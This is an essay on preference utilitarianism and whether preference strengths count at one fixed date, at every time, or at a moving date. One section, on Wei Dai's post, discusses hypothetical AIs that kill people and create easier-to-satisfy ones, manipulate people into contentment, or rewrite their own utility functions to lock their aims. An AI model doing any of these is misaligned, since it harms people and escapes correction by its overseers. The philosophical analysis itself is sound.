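# Weighting preferences by their strength at one time or across time

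## What is preference utilitarianism, and why count only preferences that already exist?

Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that best fulfils people's preferences, each weighted by its strength. Like other forms of utilitarianism, it judges acts by their consequences, and it values those consequences by summing over everyone they affect. Hedonistic utilitarianism, which is older, sums pleasure and pain instead of the fulfilment of preferences.

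Actions can change what people want. A young man who cares only for painting may go to business school and come out caring only for finance. Adding up preferences before he enrols can then favour the opposite choice from adding them up after he graduates. So the theory needs a rule about the time at which a preference's strength counts, and the usual definitions don't contain one. For example, Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* says that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction, without specifying a time.

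The shift from pleasure to preference began in economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists used to derive preferences from pleasure, so that someone preferred one thing to another because it yielded more pleasure. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, and preference itself became the basic notion. As doubts about the hedonic notion grew, utilitarian philosophers also looked for another foundation, partly for moral reasons. Fehige and Wessels (1998) point out in *Preferences* that a hedonist has to hold that we would do people a favour by secretly connecting them to a pleasure machine for the rest of their lives, and must give no weight to anyone's wishes about what happens after their death. They add that respect for people's autonomy typically lies behind the preference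 view, which counts people's own wishes.

### Fulfilment and strength

A preference counts as fulfilled when the wanted thing comes about, whether or not the person ever learns of it. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen takes this account from the philosopher Richard Brandt and illustrates it with a preference for rhinos to survive. If hunters are now killing the last rhinos, that preference is frustrated, even if the person never hears of it and feels no different.

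One could instead place the value in the pleasure that people feel when they notice that they have got what they wanted. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this a poor fit for the theory. If pleasure is what has value, it's hard to see why only pleasure from fulfilled preferences should count, and a theorist who admits the other pleasures has gone back to hedonism. The felt version also leaves out much of what people care about most. A father who wants his daughters to be happy wants them to be happy, and not merely to have the experience of believing it. (Many authors write "satisfaction" where they mean fulfilment in the sense given here.)

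A preference's strength is how much a person prefers one thing to another, and it serves as the preference's weight in the sum. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, compare a woman's strong desire for a good job with her weak desire for a new bicycle. If well-being were just the number of fulfilled desires, without weights, the theory would wrongly imply that getting the bicycle but not the job is as good for her as getting the job but not the bicycle.

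Preference utilitarianism uses the same weights to settle conflicts between people. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, imagines that he has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at his department, without setting a time. He learns that they are waiting. He would much rather cycle in than drive, but the students want him there as soon as possible. Suppose that his preference for cycling has strength 4, John's preference against it strength 3, and Mary's strength 2. The sum for cycling is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he ought to drive. His preference is the strongest of the three, but the other two together outweigh it. If Mary had stayed at home, the sum would be +1 and he could cycle. He could also cycle against both students' wishes if his preference had strength 6, because the method counts how strong the preferences are and not just how many people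 hold them.

In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about what has value when a preference is fulfilled. Österberg places the value in the fact that the preference is fulfilled, while Rabinowicz places it in the thing preferred. In McNaughton and Garrard's (1996) account of the debate, Österberg's reading goes with a detached spectator who wishes everyone well, and Rabinowicz's with a participant who enters into other people's lives and takes over their preferences as his own. The two readings give different results for hypothetical cases in which people's preferences differ from their actual ones. Suppose we want the rain forests to survive even if we stopped caring about them. On Rabinowicz's reading, their survival would still have value in that case, though it would fulfil nobody's preference. McNaughton and Garrard conclude that his view isn't a form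 of utilitarianism, since value no longer depends on anyone's faring well. Van Roojen (1996) shares the worry but thinks a version of the view might count as utilitarian if it followed the preferences people would have in the situation being assessed. Österberg's reading is the more natural one for a utilitarian. The choice between the readings makes little difference to the problem of preferences changing over time. Rønnow-Rasmussen, who adopts Österberg's reading, expects past preferences to cause much the same difficulties on either.

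### Preferences with two dates

To discuss how preferences change, we need a way to date them. The usual one comes from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, whose *Moral Thinking* (1981) contains the best-known argument for preference utilitarianism. A time-indexed preference has two dates, when someone holds it and when the thing preferred would happen. Suppose a patient has a doctor's appointment tomorrow. She wants the radio next door to stop right now, which is a now-for-now preference. She also wants the doctor to tell her the truth about her health tomorrow, which is Rønnow-Rasmussen's example of a now-for-later preference. Tomorrow she may find that she would rather not hear it, which would be a later-for-later preference.

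The last two are both her preferences about the same event, and they conflict. Whether the doctor who speaks plainly has served her preferences depends on which of the two we count, or on their relative strengths if we count both. Hare asked people to have an overriding preference that their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences be fulfilled as far as possible ("then-for-then" is his term for later-for-later). That would favour the preference she has in the surgery over the one she had the day before. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc.

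### A common scale

The sum in the cycling case makes sense only if Mary's 2 and John's 3 are measured on the same scale. Rabinowicz calls the claim that people's preferences share a scale "highly contentious" but grants it for the sake of argument, as Hare did. If the sum includes preferences from different times, the theory also needs a way to compare how strongly someone wants something now with how strongly the same person will want something later.

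Measuring the strength of preferences is comparatively easy within one person at one time. The standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. The risk of a worse outcome that someone will accept for a chance at a better one shows how far apart the outcomes are for her. But the resulting numbers have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, as degrees of temperature do. If we divide all of Mary's numbers by ten, they describe her preferences exactly as well as before, yet her −2 becomes −0.2, the sum for cycling becomes +0.8, and Rabinowicz may cycle instead of driving.

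The main doubt about adding strengths is whether they can be compared between people. Greaves and Lederman argue that a preference theorist has a separate ranking for each person, with nothing obvious in the rankings to connect them, whereas a hedonist could at least look for similar states in two people's brains. They still find it implausible to deny all facts about how one person's gains or losses compare with another's. If Donald gives five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, for example, he loses far less than the child can expect to gain. The difficulty is saying what about the two people's preferences makes this true. Fehige and Wessels give the example of a single coconut that can go to John or to Jim. They write that even with numbers drawn from each man's gambles, we are still a long way from knowing who would get more out of it.

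One family of answers broadens what people's preferences are about. Makena would rather eat meat and Laurence would rather eat fish. Perhaps each also has a preference between being Makena, with her tastes, eating meat and being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Economists and philosophers since John Harsanyi in the 1950s have called these extended preferences and hoped to use them to make comparisons between people, because a single ranking covers both lives. Greaves and Lederman allow that such preferences make sense, but they argue that a theory built on them either overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many lives incomparable, or accepts a connection between preference and well-being that they find holistic and ungrounded.

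Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, sets out a scale that could serve for both comparisons. It scores combinations of a situation and a set of preferences to have in that situation. Each person's best possible combination gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Any other combination gets the number *p* at which the person would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with probability *p* of the best and 1 − *p* of the worst. His example is Paul, a struggling artist. For Paul, the worst combination is being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences, and the best is being a successful artist with an artist's preferences. If he would swap his present life for a gamble on these two only when the chance of the best exceeds 0.8, his present life scores 0.8.

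The scale removes the arbitrary unit, but it does so by making the distance from worst to best the same for everybody. A man with mild wants and a man with fierce ones get equal spans, though whether their spans are equal is part of what was in doubt. The scale also has trouble comparing one person's preferences at different times. Suppose Paul, an artist, gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's preferences a score of 0.3. If he goes into banking and his preferences change, he may come to think that same life the best possible and give it 1. Each score fits the preferences he has when he gives it, and the scale doesn't determine which one measures how well off he is. Voorhoeve takes the case as a reason to look for a measure of welfare that doesn't rest on preferences, such as a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable. A preference utilitarian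 can't accept such a measure. Without some common scale for preferences, however rough, there is nothing to maximise, at one date or at several, so everyone who argues about the right time to measure strength has already granted that strengths can be added.

### Preferences that nobody holds yet

Adding up preferences also requires deciding which ones to count. Fehige and Wessels distinguish actual preferences, which someone has had, has or will have, from merely possible ones, which could exist but never do. Our acts affect which preferences are actual. For example, having a child creates preferences that would otherwise have remained merely possible.

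The existing-preferences restriction counts only preferences that someone actually holds, not those of people who might be created. It appeals partly because preference utilitarianism is motivated by respect for autonomy, and someone who is never conceived has no wishes to override. The restriction also avoids a problem raised by the essayist niplav (2023), who imagines that the disposition to want very strongly to have been born is partly genetic, and that we can select embryos for it or edit it in (or instil it through upbringing, if we knew how). Each person with this disposition would have a powerful preference that their creation had already fulfilled. A preference utilitarian who counts the preferences of possible people then seems bound to create such people as fast as possible, keeping a few others to look after them if they turn out to be inept.

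People selected for wanting to have been born need not be happy. Among people today, that preference may be correlated with enjoying life, but selecting very hard for one of two correlated traits usually doesn't increase the other as much. Niplav guesses that these people would not be much happier than anyone alive today. There is also little reason to consider only people. Depending on what counts as a holder of preferences, the being with the greatest possible preference for existing might be something like a web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

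This case is awkward for the theory because a preference utilitarian can't reply that the new people get no joy out of life. She chose fulfilment over felt satisfaction, and their preference is fulfilled. She may accept the conclusion, as niplav expects some to do. She may also deny that making a preference and then fulfilling it adds value, a point on which preference theorists disagree. Or she may adopt the restriction to existing preferences, in which case the wishes of the people she could breed give her no reason to breed them. Niplav thinks this restriction might, with luck, prevent such outcomes. The plausibility of the genetics matters little, because the case requires only that someone could create a strong preference and fulfil it easily.

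The restriction to existing preferences is ambiguous. If "existing" means existing at the moment of choice, then the wishes of a child who will be born next year whatever anybody does don't count yet, except so far as people alive now care about them. If it means existing at some time or other, the child's wishes count, but so do preferences that come to exist only because of the act being assessed. This second problem arises even when nobody new is born. Suppose Paul has to choose between art school, which would leave him with an artist's preferences, and business school, which would make him a contented banker. On the day he chooses, he doesn't have the banker's preferences, and whether he ever will depends on where he enrols. He can't apply a rule that counts only existing preferences until he knows which meaning of "existing" it uses.

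## What are the two ways of weighting, and what does each compute?

The two meanings of "existing" lead to two ways of adding up preferences. niplav introduces the choice between them by supposing that somebody holds a self-multiplying preference, which is a preference that there be as many holders of this same preference as possible. A preference utilitarian who counts only existing preferences can take a time *t* and "just maximize the preferences existing at" *t*. Alternatively, they can keep counting as preferences come and go, so that each enters the sum at every time somebody holds it. Paul faces the same choice when he picks a school, even without a self-multiplying preference.

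### Fixing a date

Single-time weighting fixes one date, takes the preferences and strengths found then, and maximises their fulfilment from then on. Let *T* be the date, and let *w* be an outcome, meaning the whole course that history would take after some act. The value of the outcome is

*V*(*w*, *T*) = Σ *s*(*i*, *T*) × *f*(*i*, *T*, *w*)

The sum runs over every person *i* who exists at *T*. *s*(*i*, *T*) is how strong that person's preference is at *T*, and *f*(*i*, *T*, *w*) is how far *w* fulfils it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If someone has several preferences, the sum includes a term for each. The formula gives the same answer as before for Rabinowicz's cycling case.

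As long as *T* isn't later than the act, the strengths don't depend on *w*, because the act can't change who exists at *T* or what they want then. If Paul sets *T* to the morning he chooses a school, the banker's preferences he might acquire never enter the sum, however strong they would become. If he set *T* ten years ahead, they might enter it, and his choice of school would help determine the weights he was using to make that choice.

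Single-time weighting counts in full the preferences people hold at *T* about later times (now-for-later preferences), including wishes about people who don't exist yet. If Paul's mother wants any future grandchildren to get whatever they turn out to want, the method gives weight to the grandchildren's wants, but only as far as she and others alive at *T* care about them.

### Counting at every time

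Across-time weighting takes the same sum at every time and adds the results:

*A*(*w*) = Σ Σ *s*(*i*, *t*, *w*) × *f*(*i*, *t*, *w*)

The outer sum runs over all times *t*, and the inner sum over everyone who exists at *t* if history goes as in *w*. The strengths now depend on *w* as well, because an act can affect who will exist later and what they will want. If Paul goes to art school in *w*, the sum includes an artist's preferences for as many years as he would hold them, and if he goes to business school, it includes a banker's. His preferences on the day of the choice get no special weight. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes treating preferences from different times "on a par" as letting only their strength decide which to fulfil.

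The outer sum also gives weight to how long someone holds a preference. Nick Bostrom defends this in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* with an example he calls The Wall. Alice and Bob pop into existence and live for two hours. Long after their deaths, you have to paint a wall in a single colour. Alice wanted it yellow throughout her life. Bob wanted it blue for his first hour and green for his second. All these desires were equally strong. Bostrom divides each life into one-minute segments, which he calls point-individuals, and adds up the weight of the desire in each. Yellow gets 120 units, and blue and green get 60 each, so you should paint the wall yellow. With a second person like Bob, the three colours tie at 120. With a third, blue and green overtake yellow at 180 each (Bostrom's paper prints 160, evidently a slip).

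Single-time weighting gives different answers to the same case depending on the date it uses. If the date falls in the first hour, yellow ties with blue, and if it falls in the second, yellow ties with green. If the date is the day you paint, nobody in the example exists any longer, so every colour scores zero.

Bostrom objects to counting each desire once, however long it lasts, because this would reward Bob for changing his mind. He would have two desires to fulfil where Alice has one. It would also make the theory depend on how we tell one desire from another. If Bob's favourite colour drifted smoothly from blue to green over the two hours, he would in some sense have infinitely many desires, and they would outweigh those of a thousand people who steadily want yellow.

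In Bostrom's view, the relevant duration is the time the person experiences, not clock time. Otherwise, someone who wanted to be king could sleep dreamlessly for many millennia and wake with a desire that outweighed everyone else's. So the times in the outer sum are best read as moments of experience.

Across-time weighting also requires a decision about what an unfulfilled preference is worth, which single-time weighting doesn't need. Suppose we score an unfulfilled preference −1 instead of 0, so that frustration counts against an outcome, and keep complete fulfilment at 1. In single-time weighting, this doubles every total and then subtracts the combined strength of everyone's preferences at *T*. That strength is the same for all outcomes, so the change can't alter any choice. In across-time weighting, the combined strength varies with the outcome. An act that creates a preference and half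 fulfils it raises the total on the scale from 0 to 1 but adds nothing on the scale from −1 to 1, where creating a preference that mostly goes unfulfilled lowers the total.

Bostrom argues from physics against giving weight only to people's present or latest desires. In special relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about which of two distant events came first. Whether a faraway person's desire is her latest can therefore depend on how fast you are travelling, so you could escape a moral obligation by travelling fast enough. Single-time weighting has the same problem, since observers could disagree about who exists at *T*. The double sum avoids it because it includes every moment of every life and doesn't have to match moments in one life with moments in another. On a single planet the disagreements are a small fraction of a second, so the argument makes no practical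 difference here. A theorist could also specify a frame of reference along with the date, but she would then have to explain why people's moral weight should depend on a convention.

### Wei Dai's three functions

A third procedure, moving-date weighting, uses the first formula but resets *T* to the present at every new decision. Its appeal as a compromise is that it ignores preferences that an act might create and still keeps up with what people want. Wei Dai (2010) argues that it is unstable in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

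The post starts from a question that the user DanielLC asked in 2007 on Felicifa, an online forum for utilitarians. If preference utilitarianism is about making people's preferences and the universe coincide, wouldn't it be much easier to change the preferences than the universe? Wei Dai turns this into a problem about programming a superintelligent AI and considers three functions the AI might maximise. Each adds up how good a history *w* is according to the preferences of a different set of people.

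The first, *U*, includes everyone who exists in *w*. An AI that maximised *U* might kill everyone now alive and create new people who are easier to satisfy, or it might persuade us to be content with the universe as it is. *U* is close to across-time weighting, because the people it counts depend on the history the AI brings about. But it gives each person one set of preferences for a whole life. A commenter, LauraABJ, thought that changes in preferences within a life were a far worse problem than differences between generations. Her example was a heroin addict, who really prefers heroin to a normal life for as long as the addiction lasts. To cover such changes, we have to count each person separately at each time, as *A*(*w*) does.

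The second function, *U*′, includes only the people who exist at the time of decision. This is moving-date weighting, or *V*(*w*, *T*) with *T* always set to now. It removes the AI's reason to replace us, because the AI gives full weight to our wish to stay alive and none to the contentment of the new people. But the AI's function changes as people are born and die, so the AI may later undo what it has begun.

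Wei Dai's third function, *U*″, uses single-time weighting, since it includes the people who existed at one constant time, *T*₀. Under it, the AI no longer changes its aims, but Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want the people alive at some arbitrary moment to shape the whole future. Two commenters, wedrifid and jimmy, were happy to accept *U*″.

Wei Dai also mentions a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to take account of everyone's preferences, including those of people who could exist but never will. This would mean dropping the existing-preferences restriction and finding a way to weight merely possible people. The commenter RobinZ pointed out that giving equal weight to all logically possible sets of preferences provides no guidance, since for every set there is another with the opposite preferences. Hanson replied that this would make the view impotent but not wrong. He suggested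 breaking the tie by creating the creatures that existing creatures would like to exist, and then satisfying them.

### An orchard and a football pitch

An example shows how the three rules can give different results. A village association owns a field where, in 2030, it can plant an orchard or lay a football pitch. The pitch would be permanent, but the association could fell the orchard in 2050 and lay a pitch over the stumps. That later pitch would be poor and would fulfil anyone's wish for a pitch only half as much as one laid in 2030.

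In 2030 the village has two inhabitants. Ana's preference for a lasting orchard has strength 6, and Ben's preference for a pitch has strength 3. By 2050 Ana has died and Cleo has been born. Ben's preference for a pitch still has strength 3, and Cleo also wants a pitch, with strength 5. Suppose these changes happen whatever the association does, and the two years stand for periods of equal length during which nobody's preferences change.

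| | Plant the orchard and keep it | Lay the pitch in 2030 | Plant the orchard, fell it in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for 2030 (Ana 6, Ben 3) | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sum for 2050 (Ben 3, Cleo 5) | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Both sums together | 6 | 11 | 5.5 |

Single-time weighting with the date set at 2030 uses the first row throughout. The association plants the orchard and keeps it, even though by 2050 Ana is dead and both living villagers would rather have a pitch. Across-time weighting uses the last row, so the association lays the pitch in 2030.

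Under moving-date weighting the association uses the first row in 2030 and the second in 2050. In 2030 the orchard looks best, so it plants the trees, planning to keep them. In 2050 felling scores 4 and keeping scores 0, so it fells the trees. It ends up with the history that scored lowest in 2030. Laying the pitch at the start would have scored higher on both the 2030 sum (3 against 1.5) and the 2050 sum (8 against 4).

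This is time inconsistency, in which a procedure's later choices conflict with the plan it selected earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a similar pattern in one person, who intends to put money aside for her old age but, whenever the time to do so draws near, would rather buy herself another small treat. Her preferences reverse because she gives extra weight to whatever is near. The association, which has no such bias, values a pitch in 2050 differently at the two dates because it counts different people.

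So far the association's choice has not affected what anyone wants. Suppose instead that Cleo becomes attached to whatever she grows up with, and that a childhood among the trees would give her a wish of strength 6 to keep them. The 2050 sum for keeping the orchard rises from 0 to 6, and the orchard's across-time total rises to 12, more than the pitch's 11. Across-time weighting now favours the orchard because planting it would create a strong wish for it. The 2030 sums do not change. The moving-date association would now keep its trees in 2050, by 6 to 1.5, so all three rules agree.

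### Why an agent would fix its own date

Suppose that, in the original version of the case, the association foresees in 2030 what it will do in 2050. It knows that if it plants the orchard, it will later fell it. By the 2030 sum, that outcome scores only 1.5, while laying the pitch scores 3. But planting the trees and signing a covenant that forbids anyone to fell them would score the full 6. The covenant has the same effect as fixing the date at 2030 for every later decision about the field.

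An AI that can rewrite its own program can fix the date without a covenant. Wei Dai argues that an AI using *U*′ should immediately notice that, by its current function, it would do best to change itself to use *U*″ from then on. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the orchard. Of all the histories still open at *T*₀, one scores highest by *V*(*w*, *T*₀), and an agent that keeps using this sum will steer towards that history. An agent that resets the date will later steer by other sums. It may reach the same history, but it can't reach one that scores higher by *V*(*w*, *T*₀). So, judged by the sum for *T*₀, fixing the date is never worse than leaving it free, and it is better whenever using a later sum would lead the agent away from the best history. Under uncertainty, the same argument applies to expected scores. The agent can still learn about the world after the change, because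 it has fixed only whose preferences it serves and how strong they are.

The argument assumes that nobody at *T*₀ minds how the agent makes its later decisions. The villagers of 2030 might want the association to listen to whoever lives there in 2050. That wish would count in the 2030 sum and could outweigh what the covenant gains. A commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* made the same qualification, that an AI would have reason to restrict its concern to present people only if doing so best satisfied them. Even if later people do get a say, the preferences at *T*₀ determine how much.

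*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes the same move as the one from *U*′ to *U*″, but with a different cause for the drift. It considers an artificial general intelligence (a machine with broadly human-level abilities or better) whose relative weights on future rewards change as the rewards come nearer. From its present point of view, its future selves are in some sense other agents. If it can easily modify its utility function, which scores outcomes for it, it can make its future self discount each period as its present self would want. The later self's aims would then depend entirely on what it thinks the earlier self would have wanted at the time of the modification.

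*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) seems to point the other way. It proves, within a formal model, that an agent which evaluates possible modifications looking forward from its present utility function won't choose to modify that function. In the model, the agent makes a modification only if it strictly increases value, and by its present aims the agent gains nothing from acquiring different ones. Wei Dai's AI does modify itself, but for the same reason. If it left its program alone, its aims would change as people were born and died, so it must rewrite the program to keep the aims it has now.

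### Which function is the current one?

Mitchell_Porter, another commenter on Wei Dai's post, objected that an AI would have to be badly programmed to make this change. *U*′ depends on time, so a function that always gives the value for time 0 is a different function and assigns different utilities to the same futures. "Current utility function" is therefore ambiguous when the function varies with time.

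In the orchard example, the association's "current function" in 2030 is ambiguous. It could mean the first row of the table, or the whole rule that prescribes the first row for 2030 and the second for 2050. If the association judges its options by the first row, it gains from the covenant, as Wei Dai says. If it wants to do well by the whole rule, it has to combine the rows in some way, and Porter's phrase "the utility over time of a particular future" suggests adding them. Laying the pitch in 2030 then scores highest, at 11, and the association has no reason to bind itself to the wishes of 2030.

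But adding *V*(*w*, *T*) over every date *T*, and letting the people and strengths at each date depend on *w*, gives *A*(*w*). An agent that maximised this total would be using across-time weighting. It would have no reason to fix its date, and it would again have the reason to make people easier to satisfy that *U*′ was meant to remove. Porter is right that such an agent wouldn't rewrite itself. Wei Dai defined *U*′ by the people who exist at the time of decision, though, so at any one decision it assigns a single number to each history, and the agent chooses using only that number. On this definition, Wei Dai's argument succeeds.

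An agent could also judge an act by the utility function it will have afterwards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls such agents hedonistic. It contrasts them with ignorant and realistic agents, which both judge the future by their current function, though only realistic agents allow for changes to themselves when predicting it. The paper concludes that only realistic agents perform well once they can modify themselves. An association that plants the orchard believing it will keep the orchard resembles the ignorant agent, and one that signs the covenant resembles the realistic agent. A hedonistic association would have a reason to bring about whichever 2050 sum was easiest to raise, so it would face DanielLC's problem too.

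One could also try to give the agent a desire for its date to keep moving. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* points out that this can't preserve the moving date in its original form. If a rational agent preferred its future preferences, it would already have them, and it would no longer be time-inconsistent.

Stuart Armstrong, also in the comments, proposed what he called a simple hack. The AI would consider only how a decision affects people's current expected utility, ignoring any effect on what they want, and would count deaths as very bad. For example, it might decide whether to industrialise a tribe based on what the tribe wants now, and afterwards follow the industrialised tribe's wishes. This is moving-date weighting with an added penalty for deaths. JustinShovelain asked what would keep such an AI from immediately changing itself to care only about people's current utility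 function, since by that function the change would have very high expected utility. arbimote pointed out that the AI could freeze someone to save his life and then disregard him completely, because a frozen person has no current preferences. Armstrong conceded that the hack was simple and well defined but didn't work, at least not in the naive way he had hoped.

### Is inconsistency a fault?

A defender of the moving date could accept all this and deny that it matters. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) takes a similar position on one person's choices, proposing that we choose by a weighted average of our past, present and future utilities. If someone always gives the most weight to her present self, the weights shift as a different self becomes the present one, and her preference between the same two options can switch.

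Pettigrew shows that anyone whose preferences switch can be exploited. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket rather than take the other for free. In the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights* and pay again to switch. You have now paid twice and hold the ticket you could have taken for free in the morning.

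He denies that this makes you irrational. You have no reason to expect a friend to offer you exactly these tickets at these prices and times. Having preferences that would lead to a bad series of choices in some situation isn't the same as making those choices. He compares it with taking a bet that you lose but could have won if the world had been different.

The reply is plausible for the theatre tickets. It's less convincing for a rule that an association, a government or an AI must follow for decades, because births and deaths are bound to change the sum, and many projects take long enough for the change to matter. The association wasted its orchard without anyone trying to exploit it.

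Even if Pettigrew is right that exploitability isn't irrational, his reply doesn't answer Wei Dai's argument, because that argument doesn't depend on an exploiter or on inconsistency being irrational. It assumes only an agent that judges its later conduct by the sum it uses now and can bind itself. Such an agent would switch from moving-date weighting to single-time weighting as soon as it could, and the fixed date would be whenever it happened to gain the ability to bind itself. An agent that can't bind itself can keep resetting the date, but it will sometimes undo its own work.

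## Should a preference someone no longer holds still count?

Across-time weighting includes past preferences. Many of these no longer bear on any decision, because the events they were about are over. Others, which Rønnow-Rasmussen calls past-for-now preferences, were about what is now the present. An act today can still fulfil or frustrate them, even if the people who held them have changed their minds or died.

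His main example is Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and wonders whether to sell it. After much thought, he finds that he doesn't mind either way. His sister once strongly opposed selling the home they grew up in, but she recently changed her mind and now has some interest in a sale. Tom knows that her old opposition was stronger than her new interest. Suppose their strengths are 6 and 2. If strength alone decides, Tom should keep the house for his sister's sake, though she would now like him to sell it.

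Counting duration makes the result more extreme. The English paper leaves duration aside, as a matter that Brandt had discussed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In the Swedish version, *Då-För-Nu Preferenser och Preferensutilitarism*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) grants that strictly speaking duration should count too. If the sister opposed a sale at strength 6 for twenty years, her opposition comes to 6 × 20 = 120, and she would have to want the sale at strength 2 for sixty years to match it. These totals depend on what counts as holding a preference for twenty years. Bostrom distinguishes active desires, which are present in a person's awareness, from latent ones, and notes that most desires are latent most of the time. If latent desires don't count, the sister's opposition counts only for the hours in which she thought about a sale, and a few weeks of recent family discussion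 might outweigh it.

Tom may have other reasons to sell or to keep. He might find it paternalistic to override what his sister now wants, or feel that he owes her something he doesn't owe the person she used to be. Giving some weight to one another's old wishes might even be a good practice. Rønnow-Rasmussen sets these reasons aside because a utilitarian still has to say whether fulfilling the old wish has value in itself.

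He suspects that some people, perhaps most, would find it questionable to keep the house. He thinks this is because fulfilling the sister's old wish can make her feel frustrated in her present one, and he is less sure about cases in which the present preference isn't about the person's own experience. This explanation seems too narrow. Suppose the sister lives abroad and will never find out what Tom did. She won't feel frustrated if Tom keeps the house, yet it's still odd to keep it for her sake when she would rather he sold it.

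### The empty world

Rønnow-Rasmussen also describes a more fanciful case, in which you choose which of two worlds continues to exist. In one, people are alive and have the pleasures and other experiences they want. In the other, everyone has died, but the world contains the things the dead wanted it to contain at this time. If the wishes of the dead were stronger in total than those of the living, then judging by strength alone, you should choose the world without people. He finds this counter-intuitive, as most readers probably will.

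Across-time weighting favours the empty world less readily once duration counts. The living go on having preferences, so their total grows for as long as their world lasts, while the total for the dead stays the same. The weighting still favours the empty world if the dead were numerous enough, or if the living don't have long left.

The age of the wishes may not be what makes this choice repellent. Suppose everyone alive today wanted above all for the earth to return to wilderness, with no people in it. A theory that ignored past preferences could still recommend the empty wilderness, and many people would find that hard to accept too. Part of the discomfort therefore comes from valuing fulfilment that nobody feels, which preference utilitarians accepted when they gave up hedonism. Tom's case is the better test of past preferences, because both wishes belong to the same living person, who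 has abandoned only one of them.

### Never counting them

A preference utilitarian can say that past preferences always, never, or sometimes count equally with present ones. We should expect the first answer from the unrestricted theory, on which fulfilling any preference has value. That answer leads to the results in Tom's case and the empty world, so Rønnow-Rasmussen looks for a theory of value that would support a different one.

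One reason to ignore past preferences would be that nobody can fulfil them any more. A defender might say that fulfilment is a relation between a preference and its object, that both must exist for the relation to hold, and that a past preference no longer exists. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that there would then be no real point in having preferences of a kind that people plainly do have. Someone may want to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then she would selfishly prefer to keep it. People also make deathbed wishes, and we understand what it would take to carry them out. On Brandt's account, fulfilment does not depend on whether anyone still has the desire.

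Another possible reason not to count past preferences is that fulfilling them, though possible, has no value. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this would follow if value lay in the pleasure of experiencing fulfilment. Pleasure here could be a distinctive feeling, or any experience the person has a favourable attitude towards. The dead experience nothing, and Tom's sister would get no such pleasure from his keeping a house she would like him to sell. But requiring people to experience the fulfilment also leaves out many present wishes, such as the father's wish for his daughters' happiness.

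### Preferences conditional on their own persistence

Some preferences no longer count once the person loses them, because she wanted the thing only on the condition that she would still want it later. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such preferences as implicitly conditional on their own persistence. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, credits Parfit with the distinction and gives an example. Suppose you are ordering a huge dinner in a restaurant and want dessert afterwards, not realising that the dinner will leave you with no appetite for it. If your desire for dessert is conditional on its own persistence, you don't now prefer getting an unwanted dessert to getting none, so you can refuse it later without frustrating your earlier desire.

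Bricker explains this by taking preferences to be about whole possible worlds, which include what you will want as well as what you will eat. After the meal, you no longer want dessert, so the choice is between a world where you get dessert without wanting it and one where you neither want it nor get it. Your earlier self also prefers the second world, so your earlier and later selves don't actually conflict.

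In Rønnow-Rasmussen's formulation, a person now prefers that something happen tomorrow, provided she still prefers it then. If she no longer does, nobody can fulfil or frustrate the preference, and he thinks it reasonable to say that it has ceased to exist. So he doesn't count leaving out Parfit's class of preferences as excluding past preferences.

How much of the problem this removes depends on how common such preferences are. Parfit thought they were notably the desires that we expect to give us satisfaction if fulfilled, or distress if not. Rønnow-Rasmussen accepts that some exist but suspects there may be few, since a preference with a built-in condition about itself must have a rather complex content. He adds that a change of mind alone is no evidence for such a condition, because the person may still have the old desire, only weaker than the new one. If that is true of Tom's sister,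 she still has a little of her old opposition, which can count in the present at its reduced strength.

Bricker suggests telling the two kinds of preference apart by imagining a question to the earlier self. In the years when Tom's sister opposed a sale, we could have asked her whether Tom should keep the house even if she came to want it sold. If she opposed the sale because she loved spending her summers there, she would probably have said no. If she thought the family owed it to their parents, she might have said yes. Rønnow-Rasmussen's description of the case fits either answer, and the case is a problem for across-time weighting only if she would have said yes. Preferences based on tastes, habits and plans for enjoyment will mostly turn out to be conditional, so excluding Parfit's class probably removes a large share of everyday changes of mind, even if people rarely think consciously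 about the condition.

### Ideals and the wishes of the dead

Other preferences fail the test. Bricker imagines a man whose lifelong passion has been to write a masterpiece and become famous after his death. He finishes the book, then catches a deadly disease. His last act is to decide whether to send the manuscript to a publisher, and if he doesn't, no one will ever discover it. He decides, neither on a whim nor in a frenzy, that he no longer cares about posthumous fame and prefers not to publish. Had someone asked him in his youth whether to leave the completion of his life's work to an altered later self, he would probably have answered "definitely not!"

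Bricker concludes that the conflict is genuine and that the man's earlier preferences should have weight. Bricker is discussing prudence, which for him means making the best of one's life as seen from no particular time in it. He also mentions a future-directed kind of prudence, which counts only present and future preferences. On that view, the dying man should leave the book unpublished. It would have been prudent for him when he was young to take account of what his dying self would want, but the dying man doesn't have to take account of what his younger self wanted.

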